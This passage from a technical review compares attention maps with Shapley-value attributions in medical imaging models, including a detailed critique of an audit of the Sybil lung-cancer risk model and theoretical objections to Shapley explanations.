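- **Adjacent Pairs** has two classes. A set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 3 is evidence only if there is also a 2 or a 4.

Each map's score was the average of how well it found the supporting digits and how well it found the opposing ones, with 100 as a perfect score. For attention, low weights counted as a sign of opposing evidence.

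| | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, average of both | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Attention | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Additive model's patch scores | 76.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Each digit run through the model alone | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

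Attention was good at finding the supporting digits in Four Bags, but its average of 53.1 implies a score of only about 19 on the opposing digits. Random scores got about 32 on those digits, so low attention was a worse guide to opposing evidence than guessing.

Running each digit through the model alone identified opposing evidence much better than attention did. A digit on its own always has an attention weight of 1, so this method ignores differences in attention. It still found supporting digits about as well as attention did.

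The additive model's patch scores were more balanced than attention but less accurate on supporting digits, and on Four Bags they varied widely between training runs. Removing interactions between patches also hurt classification on Adjacent Pairs, where the additive model scored 81.0, the standard model 85.7, and TransMIL, a transformer that lets patches exchange information, 94.6.

CAR-MIL, Chraki and colleagues' own method, trains a second set of attention weights alongside the first. The two sets must stay similar, but the second must make the correct class less likely. The first map then shows supporting evidence, and the second shows where more attention would weaken the prediction. When the researchers measured similarity between the weights one way, the two maps had a correlation of −0.67 on slides from BRACS, a breast tissue dataset. With another measure, the correlation averaged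 0.20 and varied greatly between slides, so the second map depends partly on the choice of measure. The method also changes how the model trains, so it cannot explain a model already in use.

Chraki and colleagues removed patches from breast cancer slides in order of attention. The standard model's confidence did not fall steadily, which suggests that the most attended patches did not always support the prediction. This agrees with Rahnfeld and colleagues' removal tests, in which attention rollout did worse than removal-based maps.

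Other recent papers repeat the criticism of attention without measuring the problem directly. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, argue that attention does not faithfully capture how a model decides. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, say that researchers have barely investigated whether slide heatmaps are valid, and propose a general framework for evaluating them. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, point out that even an accurate heatmap can mark two influential regions without showing how the model combines them. Their method measures how closely a model's behaviour matches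 human-readable decision rules.

### Statistical tests of attended tissue

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, ask whether a strongly attended patch really differs from normal tissue. Their test has three steps:

1. Select the patches whose raw attention scores exceed a threshold.
2. For each one, find the most similar patches in a separate collection of normal tissue and choose a representative one.
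3. Test whether the difference between the two patches is larger than chance would explain.

An ordinary significance test would be misleading here because the model has already picked out unusual patches. If a slide has 1,000 normal patches, about 50 will pass a 5% test by chance, and attention may select those. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the observed difference given that the procedure selected these two patches. On artificial data and handwritten digits, this kept false positives at the intended rate. They also applied the test to real slides.

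A significant result means that the tissue is unusual, but it doesn't show that the tissue raised the tumour score. Benign tissue that resembles cancer could differ clearly from the normal reference and still lower the score. A patch can also pass the attention threshold without getting much more weight than the others. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, a sigmoid limits the raw attention scores to between 0 and 1 before the softmax, so the most attended patch can get at most about 2.7 times the weight of the least attended.

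### Finding tumour and explaining a score

Attention often locates tumour well. On CAMELYON16, Chraki and colleagues measured how well it picked out the patches that pathologists had marked. The standard model scored 93.2 out of 100, and several variants scored slightly higher. Attention maps also take little compute to produce, and a pathologist can compare them with the tissue.

However, a model can classify slides well and still produce a poor map. TransMIL classified the slides almost perfectly, scoring 99.9, but its map scored only 28.2 for locating tumour. This may be because TransMIL, like a vision transformer, mixes information between patches before the final classification.

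A map that matches a pathologist's outline may also be less faithful to the model than another map. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, tested this on small squares of tissue from CAMELYON16, using three convolutional networks. The study did not include attention maps, but it compared a fast SHAP method with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM:

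| | Grad-CAM++ | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with pathologists' outlines (IoU, best network) | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Average fall in tumour probability as top-ranked pixels are removed | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Seconds per square | 0.06 | 14.2 |

Neither lead is large, and the difference in overlap was not statistically significant. Costa da Silva used absolute SHAP values for the overlap, so tissue that lowered the tumour score counted as highlighted. The difference in computing time is much clearer. He estimates that a slide contains 10,000 to 50,000 such squares. At 14.2 seconds each, SHAP would take about 39 to 197 hours per slide. This helps explain why attention maps remain popular.

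### Attention labelled as contribution

Some papers describe attention weights as contributions. In *FOCUS*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a model for diagnosing brain tumours during surgery. To find out which tissue types go with particular mutations, they grouped "high-contribution patches" into ten types. According to their methods section, the "patch contribution scores" come from the model's attention branch and are rescaled within each slide.

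The label "contribution score" is especially misleading for DSMIL, the pooling method they used. Zhang and colleagues describe DSMIL as basing a patch's attention on how similar its features are to those of one critical patch in the slide. The score therefore reflects similarity to that patch and has no sign.

The researchers then took the 100 most attended patches from each slide and compared how often each tissue type appeared. One type has fewer cells and includes tissue surrounding neurons. Its share of these patches was about 20 percentage points higher in tumours with an IDH gene mutation than in tumours without one. This is evidence that the mutation is associated with the tissue the model attends to, and the association may be medically useful. But the same tissue could have raised the model's score for the mutation, lowered it or left it unchanged.

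## The Sybil audit: attended regions with negative contributions

Researchers have to change the attended tissue and run the model again to find out whether that tissue raises or lowers the model's score. Sobieski and colleagues did this with Sybil by replacing parts of CT scans with generated tissue and recording how the predicted risk changed. They started with lung nodules, the small spots that radiologists check for cancer, and then did the same for regions selected using Sybil's attention.

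### How Sybil calculates risk

*Sybil* (Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one low-dose CT scan, without demographic or clinical data. Its developers used more than 28,000 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study.

Sybil passes the features from its three-dimensional convolutional network to an attention branch and a max-pooling branch. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) describes how a final layer combines the two results into a cumulative risk for each year. Sybil averages the predictions of five separately trained copies of this model.

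The attention map may not show every region that affects the predicted risk, because a region with almost no attention can still contribute through the maximum branch if it contains the highest value of some feature.

Sybil's developers also trained its attention directly. They penalised wrong predictions, as well as attention that did not match the available information about which lung had the cancer and where radiologists had drawn boxes around lesions. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) describes a commercial variant of Sybil that keeps a similar penalty based on nodule locations. The variant uses these locations only in training and afterwards needs only the scan.

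This training gives reason to expect attention on nodules, but it does not make the nodules raise the risk score. The penalties depend on where the attention falls, not on how the model uses the information there. They also provide no target for scans without annotations, although the attention must still fall somewhere.

Lee and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), thought it plausible that training on heavy smokers had left Sybil less able to recognise cancers in people who smoked little or never. Measuring accuracy is not enough to test an explanation like this, because it does not show how Sybil uses a scan.

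The audit explains one output, the logit of Sybil's base risk. Sybil calculates its yearly risks by adding to the base risk. In one of the audit's datasets, the base risk correlated with the yearly risks at 0.90 to 0.97.

### Replacing nodules with healthy tissue

The audit's main method is SHNAP (SHapley Nodule Attribution Profiles). It treats the nodules in a scan as the players and replaces a nodule with tissue from a diffusion model, a network that generates images in many small steps. The audit's diffusion model fills in a hole in the scan and leaves the rest unchanged.

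Sobieski and colleagues trained the generator on small cubes from the screening trial's scans. They cut randomly shaped holes covering up to 40% of each cube, and the generator learned to restore the missing content. Training required no nodule labels. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lungs, so the most likely content for a hole in the lung is healthy tissue.

In a test on 3,226 cubes, the generator's average error was 66 Hounsfield units, which measure CT brightness on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. The best of the other methods, a generator called MAISIv2, had an error of 147 but scored slightly better on structural similarity (0.68 against 0.60). Sobieski and colleagues had trained their own generator to fill holes, whereas they had adapted MAISIv2 to do so.

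SHNAP has four steps:

1. Replace each nodule separately and save the generated tissue.
2. Put all the generated tissue into the scan to make a version without nodules.
3. Restore the original nodules in every possible combination and run Sybil on each version.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores.

A scan with five nodules needs five rounds of generation and 32 runs of Sybil. Because the method tests every combination, it avoids the sampling error that affects Shapley estimates for large numbers of patches. The formula in the last step is

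$$f \approx \mu + \sum_i \phi_i n_i + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}\, n_i n_j$$

where $f$ is the logit and $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. The baseline $\mu$ is the empty-set score, which comes from the scan with every nodule replaced. It reflects the bones, the remaining lung tissue and everything else in the picture. Each $\phi_i$ is a nodule's main effect, and each $\phi_{ij}$ is the interaction of a pair.

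A nodule's ordinary Shapley value includes both its main effect and half of each of its pairwise interactions, so it can be zero or more even when the main effect is negative.

### How well the method held up

Two radiologists judged whether each of 40 cubes was real. Half were real healthy tissue, and in the other half the generator had replaced a nodule. The radiologists' accuracy was 0.57, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to answer "real". But the test was small. If the figure combines 40 judgements from each radiologist, its 95% interval is about 0.46 to 0.68, so they may have been somewhat able to spot the replacements. A neural network might also react to traces that people cannot see.

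The audit then tested the formula on two datasets, the test portion of LUNA25 and iLDCT. LUNA25 as a whole contains 4,069 scans selected from the screening trial. Its malignant nodules were confirmed by biopsy and its benign ones by two years without change. iLDCT contains 243 scans from 145 patients and has more severe cases.

For most scans, the baseline and main effects alone reproduced Sybil's scores almost perfectly. Adding pairwise interactions removed nearly all the exceptions. The remaining poor fits mostly involved unusually large nodules, which the generator had trouble replacing. Sobieski and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support their hypothesis that Sybil's score is approximately a sum of nodule effects and pairwise interactions.

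Arithmetic guarantees part of this fit. A scan with one nodule has two scores, which a baseline and one main effect can always reproduce. A scan with two nodules has four scores, which a baseline, two main effects and one interaction can always reproduce. The fit with interactions therefore tests the hypothesis only in scans with three or more nodules. LUNA25 contains 6,163 nodules, about 1.5 per scan. If every scan has at least one, at least 48% have exactly one and at least 74% have one or two.

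To check stability, Sobieski and colleagues repeated the analysis of iLDCT five times with different random starting points for the generator. The values hardly changed. They also tried four simple replacements: the average brightness of the whole scan, the average of its visible part, the median, and a fixed brightness typical of lung tissue. On average, the standard deviation across these four was orders of magnitude larger than across the five generated versions.

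This comparison favours the generator because the two standard deviations measure different things. The generator's reflects random noise across five runs, while the one for simple fills reflects switching between four kinds of fill. Any of the simple fills would have a standard deviation of zero if repeated five times. The result does show that simple fills are a poor basis for explaining Sybil, since the answer depends heavily on which one a researcher picks. Comparing several realistic generators would show whether the SHNAP values also depend on the choice of generator.

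### What the nodules contributed

To compare scans, Sobieski and colleagues calculated the nodules' relative contribution:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is Sybil's predicted risk for the original scan and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the risk with all nodules replaced. Both are probabilities, not logits. If $R$ is 0.6, the nodules account for 60% of the predicted risk.

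In LUNA25, most values for scans with only benign nodules were low, but some were high. The values for scans with cancer formed two clusters, one near zero. Sobieski and colleagues took the cluster near zero as a sign that Sybil often ignores known lesions and relies on the background. In iLDCT, nodules accounted for more of the risk, including in some benign cases.

The replacement procedure could explain some of the values near zero. LUNA25 gives only the position of each nodule, so the researchers used spheres to mark which tissue to replace. If part of an irregular nodule lay outside its sphere, Sybil could still respond to that part, and the generator might use it to reconstruct some of the nodule. This is less likely in iLDCT, where radiologists had outlined the nodules precisely.

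Sybil can treat nodules differently from one scan to the next. In one false alarm, five nodules accounted for 60% of the risk, nearly all of it due to a large, dense one in the upper right lung. Sobieski and colleagues considered this understandable, because a radiologist would also find that nodule suspicious. In another false alarm, nodules accounted for 78% of the risk, mostly because of one with a dense centre and a hazy area. In the patient's follow-up scans, however, Sybil's score depended mainly on a different nodule. The researchers saw this shift as a reason not to trust the model, even though the original high score was defensible.

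Sybil also greatly underestimated the risk in a patient with cancer. It gave more weight to a nodule with a spiky outline than to one by the pleura, the membrane around the lung, but the two nodules together accounted for only 11% of the predicted risk. In another patient's scans from consecutive years, Sybil gave almost no weight to a malignant nodule by the pleura.

### Nodules that counted against cancer

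In one malignant case, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, but the nodules' main effects were negative. A positive interaction between the nodules cancelled these effects, so their total contribution was close to zero. Nearly all of the predicted risk came from the background. Sobieski and colleagues describe the prediction as right for the wrong reasons.

An invented case with two nodules shows what this pattern can mean:

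| Nodules present | none | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit relative to the baseline | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each nodule has a main effect of −1, so it lowers the score by 1 when the other is absent. Their interaction is +2, so each nodule raises the score by 1 when the other is present, and removing either from the full scan would lower the predicted risk. Each nodule's Shapley value is 0, the average of these two effects.

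In this example, each nodule supports the prediction in the unaltered scan, so it would be misleading to say that the nodules count as evidence against cancer in Sybil. Replacing both nodules leaves the score unchanged, so the conclusion that the background accounts for the high score still holds.

Sobieski and colleagues also found that the background score tended to be higher for older patients in both datasets, though the evidence was modest (p-values of 0.05 and 0.027). They suggest that Sybil infers age from general features such as bone density. Age is a risk factor for lung cancer, so some reliance on the background could be medically reasonable.

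### Adding nodules instead of removing them

The audit used a second method, SNAP, to test whether Sybil's response depends on a nodule's position. SNAP copies a nodule from one patient's scan into another's, adds some noise to it, and uses the diffusion model to blend it into its new surroundings. The attribution is the resulting change in Sybil's logit. Radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules to find a noise level that preserved each nodule's character without leaving visible artefacts.

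In one patient, the researchers inserted the same malignant nodule at more than 5,000 positions. Sybil responded strongly at one site in the base of the lung, less at one near the pleura, and not at all at a third. They then made about 200,000 insertions using 20 nodules and 12 scans. Nodules had larger effects in the upper parts of the lungs, which agrees with established clinical risk models.

Sybil also responded less to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung, which fits its underestimation of some nodules by the pleura. Distance from the edge alone explained only about 7% of the variation in the scores, while distance and differences between nodules together explained 46%. Sybil's response to benign nodules did not show the same decline.

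This weakness matters because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually starts in the outer lung. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the zeros that convolutional networks add around the border of an image. But those zeros surround the whole scan, and the edge of the lung lies some distance inside it, so this explanation needs testing.

### Extending the method to attended regions

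SHNAP can detect a problem only if it involves a nodule. To look for other influences on Sybil, Sobieski and colleagues extended SHNAP to arbitrary regions and called this version generalized SHNAP. They applied a threshold to Sybil's attention map, treated the resulting regions as players and used the same generator to replace them.

Many of these regions did not overlap with nodules but still affected the score. In one scan, the attention map produced five regions. The one with the largest effect contained an object that looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, pressed between the patient and the scanner table. Another, which contained part of the patient's jawbone, lowered the predicted risk.

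Sobieski and colleagues suggest that Sybil mistook the jawbone for a large, solitary mass resembling a benign nodule. The replacement test alone cannot confirm this, because the generated content might have raised the predicted risk by looking unusual in that part of the scan, or the visible jawbone might have affected how Sybil processed the surrounding area. The radiologists' realism test included only lung tissue, so it does not show how convincingly the generator can replace a jawbone.

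In the most serious example, two symmetrical heart-monitoring (ECG) electrodes outside the body together accounted for half of the predicted risk in a patient without cancer. The researchers think Sybil may have learned to associate electrodes with serious illness. This single case doesn't show how often the effect occurs, but inserting electrodes into scans from many patients, as the audit did with nodules, would help answer that.

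The audit found similar problems with an enlarged thyroid gland and with a metal object behind a patient's back. These effects were undesirable whether positive or negative, because neither finding indicates lung cancer.

To check whether Sybil reacts to any change, Sobieski and colleagues also replaced random regions of the lungs that contained neither nodules nor attention-based regions. Almost all the contributions were close to zero, so the generator's edits alone are unlikely to have caused the large effects elsewhere in the lungs. The evidence is weaker for objects such as gown snaps and jawbones, because all the control regions were inside the lungs.

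### Why the attended regions leaned negative

Sobieski and colleagues calculated the relative contribution of attention-based regions in the same way as for nodules and plotted it against Sybil's predicted risk. Negative values were more prominent in these plots than in the plots for nodules. They report this only as a visible difference and give neither a statistical test nor the attention threshold.

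The researchers scored both sets of regions with the same Shapley-style procedure and used attention only to choose which regions to test. Once a region passed the threshold, its attention weight no longer mattered, so a barely selected region counted the same as the one with the highest weight. The divergence is therefore between two choices of region, not between attention scores and Shapley scores.

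The plotted values also describe all of a scan's regions together. By the sum rule, a negative relative contribution means the regions' Shapley values add up to less than zero. One strongly negative region could outweigh several positive ones, so the plots do not show what share of individual regions lowered the risk.

Several differences between nodules and attended regions could have produced the shift. Attended regions can include bones, medical equipment and tissue around a nodule, and they may be larger than nodules. As in the earlier example of attention pooling, a strongly attended region can also lower the score because it provides weaker evidence for cancer than the rest of the scan.

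### The effect of the formula

The formula for the relative contribution could also exaggerate the shift. It is the same as

$$R = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

The fraction cannot be negative, so $R$ can never exceed 1. There is no fixed lower limit, however, because the risk without the regions can be many times the risk with them. Equal changes in opposite directions therefore give very different values:

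| Risk with the regions | Risk without them | Change in logit due to the regions | Relative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | +1.14 | +0.67 |
| 2% | 6% | −1.14 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1% | +2.40 | +0.90 |
| 1% | 10% | −2.40 | −9.00 |

If half the scans had the values in the first row and half had those in the second, the average change in logit would be zero, but the average relative contribution would be −0.67.

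Low predicted risks make large negative values more likely, and Sybil's predictions are often low. In a group of hospital patients, *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* found a median predicted one-year risk of 3.1% for those diagnosed with lung cancer and 1.1% for the others. If the attended regions reduced a predicted risk from 2.2% to 1.1%, their relative contribution would be −1, even though the risk fell by only 1.1 percentage points.

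This asymmetry comes from the formula, not from the audit's findings. It cannot explain the divergence by itself, because the plots for nodules use the same formula, but it could if attended regions had larger effects than nodules in both directions. Suppose nodules change the logit by +0.2 in half of the scans and −0.2 in the other half, while attended regions change it by +1.5 and −1.5. At low risks, the relative contributions would be about +0.18 and −0.22 for nodules, but +0.78 and −3.5 for attended regions. The plot for attended regions would extend much further below zero, even though each set raised the risk as often as it lowered it.

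The formula never changes the sign of a contribution, so counting the scans with negative values would show whether attended regions lower the risk more often than nodules do. Plotting the changes in logit would show the size of the effects without the asymmetry. Both analyses could use the audit's existing scores, and comparing the two sets of regions within the same scans would control for differences between patients.

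If attended regions still tended to have negative contributions, researchers could repeat the analysis at several attention thresholds and with regions matched in size to the nodules. To test whether attention itself is related to negative contributions, they would also need to compare the attended regions with low-attention regions of similar size, content and position.

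## How to read a disagreement

When an attention map and a Shapley attribution highlight different regions, some researchers trust only the regions that both highlight, while others rely on the Shapley values. Some see no conflict between the two, and others treat the difference as a reason to investigate.

### Four responses to conflicting maps

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that drafts radiology reports from X-rays and comes with several kinds of heatmap, including attention rollout and a version of Grad-CAM. They argue that attention-based and gradient-based maps fail in different ways, so agreement between them deserves more trust than any single map.

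Agreement between two maps is most informative if their errors are independent. In that case, if each map wrongly highlights a certain region in 20% of images, both will do so in 4%. If the errors always coincide, the figure stays at 20% and agreement adds nothing. Maps from the same network can easily share errors, for example by favouring the centre of the image. Mall and colleagues do not report how often their maps agreed, or whether the model was more accurate when they did.

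Finding the right region also does not guarantee the right answer. On one set of chest X-rays, the attended region fell within the radiologists' box in 90.2% of cases, but only 61.2% of the answers were correct. Mall and colleagues see the high hit rate as a sign that the model uses the image, but the region was also right for at least 74% of the wrong answers, or at least 29% of all cases.

*Ring-based Spatial Transformer*, the study of pedestrian flow, gives Shapley values the deciding role and treats attention as a supplementary tool, using SHAP to make up for attention's limits. There are good reasons to favor Shapley values. Unlike attention, they have a sign and explain a particular output, and they predicted the effects of removal better in most of the image tests.

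Shapley values depend on which inputs are treated as players and what replaces the inputs that are removed. In the pedestrian study, attention scored eight distance zones, while SHAP scored 120 features, 15 for each zone. A zone can matter a great deal even if each of its features contributes little. SHAP's low values for the innermost zone therefore do not prove that its attention score was too high.

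*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the two methods as complements, with SHAP to interpret the measurements and attention to interpret the timing. Its models predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from hourly hospital records. If the methods measure different things, their disagreement doesn't mean that either has failed. The definitions of attention weights and Shapley values support this view.

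Attention maps and Shapley attributions answer different but related questions. If no other token in a vision transformer gives a patch any attention in any layer, dropping that patch cannot change the class score. A patch with very little attention everywhere but a large Shapley value therefore needs an explanation. Its value vectors might be unusually long, or whatever replaces the patch in the Shapley calculation might receive attention that the original did not. People also use both kinds of map to argue that the model relied on a certain region, in which case a conflict between the maps matters.

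*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) treats contradictions between explanations as reasons to investigate. Its software explains random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. It displays if-then rules from the trees next to attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP, so that experts can look for contradictions and check them against their own knowledge. Investigating a surprising region of an image can likewise reveal a problem that no one thought to look for, as it did with the ECG electrodes in the Sybil audit.

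Many contradictions may not point to a real fault. XALIGN counts how often a range of values appears in the rules, which does not measure how much that range affects predictions. A high count can therefore conflict with a small SHAP value even if nothing is wrong with the model. Three specialists found the software useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but such a small evaluation cannot show how many contradictions point to a real fault.

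### The matching condition

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Its protocol also requires comparing the methods on the same output and in the same units, and checking each estimate against one that uses more samples. For attention and Shapley values, the main things to match are the output, players, replacement and value function.

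The three-patch example from the beginning meets all of these requirements. Removing each patch once gave effects of 4, 2 and −1 for A, B and C, while their Shapley values were 3, 1 and −1. Both calculations used the same table of scores, so the difference comes from an interaction between A and B in the model.

Attention cannot meet all four requirements:

| Requirement | Can attention meet it? |
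|---|---|
| Same output | only if the map uses gradients for the chosen class |
| Same players | yes, if researchers add up the attention within each region |
| Same replacement | no, because the calculation does not replace anything |
| Same value function | no, because attention does not score partial images |

Building a game out of attention weights does not solve the problem, because its payoff is not the class score.

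The condition is slightly too strict, because two different quantities can be informative together if a formula connects them. In the earlier attention-pooling model, the effect of a patch in the full image was $a_i(s_i - z)/(1-a_i)$. If a patch has an attention weight of 0.6 and an effect of −0.45, its own score $s_i$ must be 0.3 below the model's score $z$, which you can't work out from either number alone. Deep transformers have no such simple formula, so this reasoning does not work for them.

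Sobieski and colleagues, working with Sybil, used attention only to choose regions and then tested all regions in the same way. This approach avoids much of the mismatch, and what remains is in the players.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Shapley values can settle a disagreement only if they measure what is in dispute. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values often cannot show how small changes to the input affect the model's output.

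Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method obeys the sum rule. A linear method has to treat features separately when the model does: if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also has two conditions:

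- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

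$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of flagging a model whose output falls, and specificity is the lowest probability of not flagging one whose output rises. A test with a sensitivity of 80% can have a specificity of at most 20%, which is no better than flagging 80% of models at random.

An invented example with one feature shows why. The feature is a pixel with a brightness of 1, and its replacement has a brightness of 0. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 2 as brightness goes from 0 to 1. In another, the score rises from 0 to 3 at a brightness of 0.5, then falls to 2 at a brightness of 1. The sum rule gives the pixel an attribution of 2 in both models, but making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

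Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any attribution and any local behaviour, there is a model that behaves that way locally and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients can therefore agree exactly and still reveal nothing about how the model responds to small changes, which is another reason not to treat agreement as confirmation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the theorem as proof that disagreement is unavoidable, but the theorem is about what we can learn from attributions, not whether they agree.

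Despite the theorem, Shapley values can still correctly describe the effect of removal. In the example, the value of 2 is exactly the difference in the model's output between showing the pixel and replacing it. But without more knowledge of the model, a positive value for a nodule does not show that a slightly larger nodule would raise the risk score, and a value of zero does not show that the model is insensitive to the nodule.

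Since this is a worst-case result, Shapley values could still work well for the models people train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three sets of small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about features as large as nodules.

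Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly by running it on changed inputs. If the output cannot change by more than $L$ times the change in the input, then $n$ random runs will detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a probability of 92% for one feature. For ten pixels that can all vary, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

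Using nodules or segments as players instead of pixels may also help when features are correlated, provided these groups match what the model uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but attributions to groups can succeed.

### Objections to the game itself

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both common ways of filling in missing features cause problems. One way, filling them in independently of the visible features, can create impossible inputs. In their example, a model has three features, and the third is always the product of the other two. Filling in the third independently gives the model a combination it never saw in training, and its output for that combination affects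 the explanation.

The other way is to fill in the hidden features with values that fit the visible ones. This requires a separate model of how the features are related. Sundararajan and Najmi also found that it can give credit to features that the model being explained doesn't use.

Kumar and colleagues also show that redundant features change Shapley values. Suppose a score rises by 6 only when patches A and B are both visible, so each has a Shapley value of 3. A third patch, C, always contains the same information as B, so A with either B or C is enough. If the researcher counts C as a player, A's value rises to 4, B's falls to 1, and C also gets 1, although the model's predictions for real images stay the same.

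One reply is that different choices suit different questions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers leave their choice unstated or present the result as the only correct one. Realistic replacements, such as the generated tissue in the Sybil audit, can also reduce the problem of impossible inputs, but they do not solve redundancy, and the values still depend on the generator.

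*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva found functions in which irrelevant features have nonzero Shapley values and relevant features have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

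A small invented case shows what the dispute is about. The output is 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and otherwise 0. In the input, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The first feature guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant by this definition. If missing features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average outputs are:

| Known features | none | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
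| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Learning $x_2$ first lowers the average output by 0.25, and learning it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.125. This correctly measures how much knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output on average, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what guaranteed the output.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem arises partly because the calculation includes sets of features it should ignore. The paper concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, but this problem counts more against the choice of game (the function that scores each set of features) than against Shapley's formula. The logical definition of relevance may also be too strict for image networks. A set of patches guarantees a prediction only if no change to the other patches could alter it,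 so the set might have to include most of the image.

### Similar predictions, different explanations

Models can reach similar predictions in different ways, so accurate predictions do not show which explanation is right. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* studied networks that predict how authentic people will find AI-generated images. The researchers trained ten versions of a small prediction module for each of six pretrained networks, using 1,367 images in total. Several networks predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the human ratings.

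In a comparison of heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking, the maps for networks that predicted well were usually stable across versions of the same network, but maps for different networks generally agreed only weakly. Two networks had mainly learned to track image quality instead of authenticity. The weak agreement between networks does not show that the maps were wrong, since each network could have relied on different parts of the image.

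An average over several models can hide differences between them. In Sybil, for example, a region could raise the score in some of the five copies and lower it in others. Calculating the region's contribution to each copy's score would show whether this happens.

The choice of explanation method can also change a comparison between models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays. They compared heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. The overlap between the two maps (IoU) was:

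| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appeared most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other, although ResNet50V2 appeared least stable with both. Elangovan and Ting do not think that methods must agree, but they argue that researchers should either limit a claim about stability to the method they used or test it with several methods. The same caution applies to claiming that a model "ignores" a region because it is dark in one map.

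### Controls with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it did not correct for the large number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that methods for explaining neural networks can make similar mistakes. In one example, a simple classifier was trained to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative from the internal vectors of a text transformer with random weights. It did better than chance, although the transformer had learned nothing.

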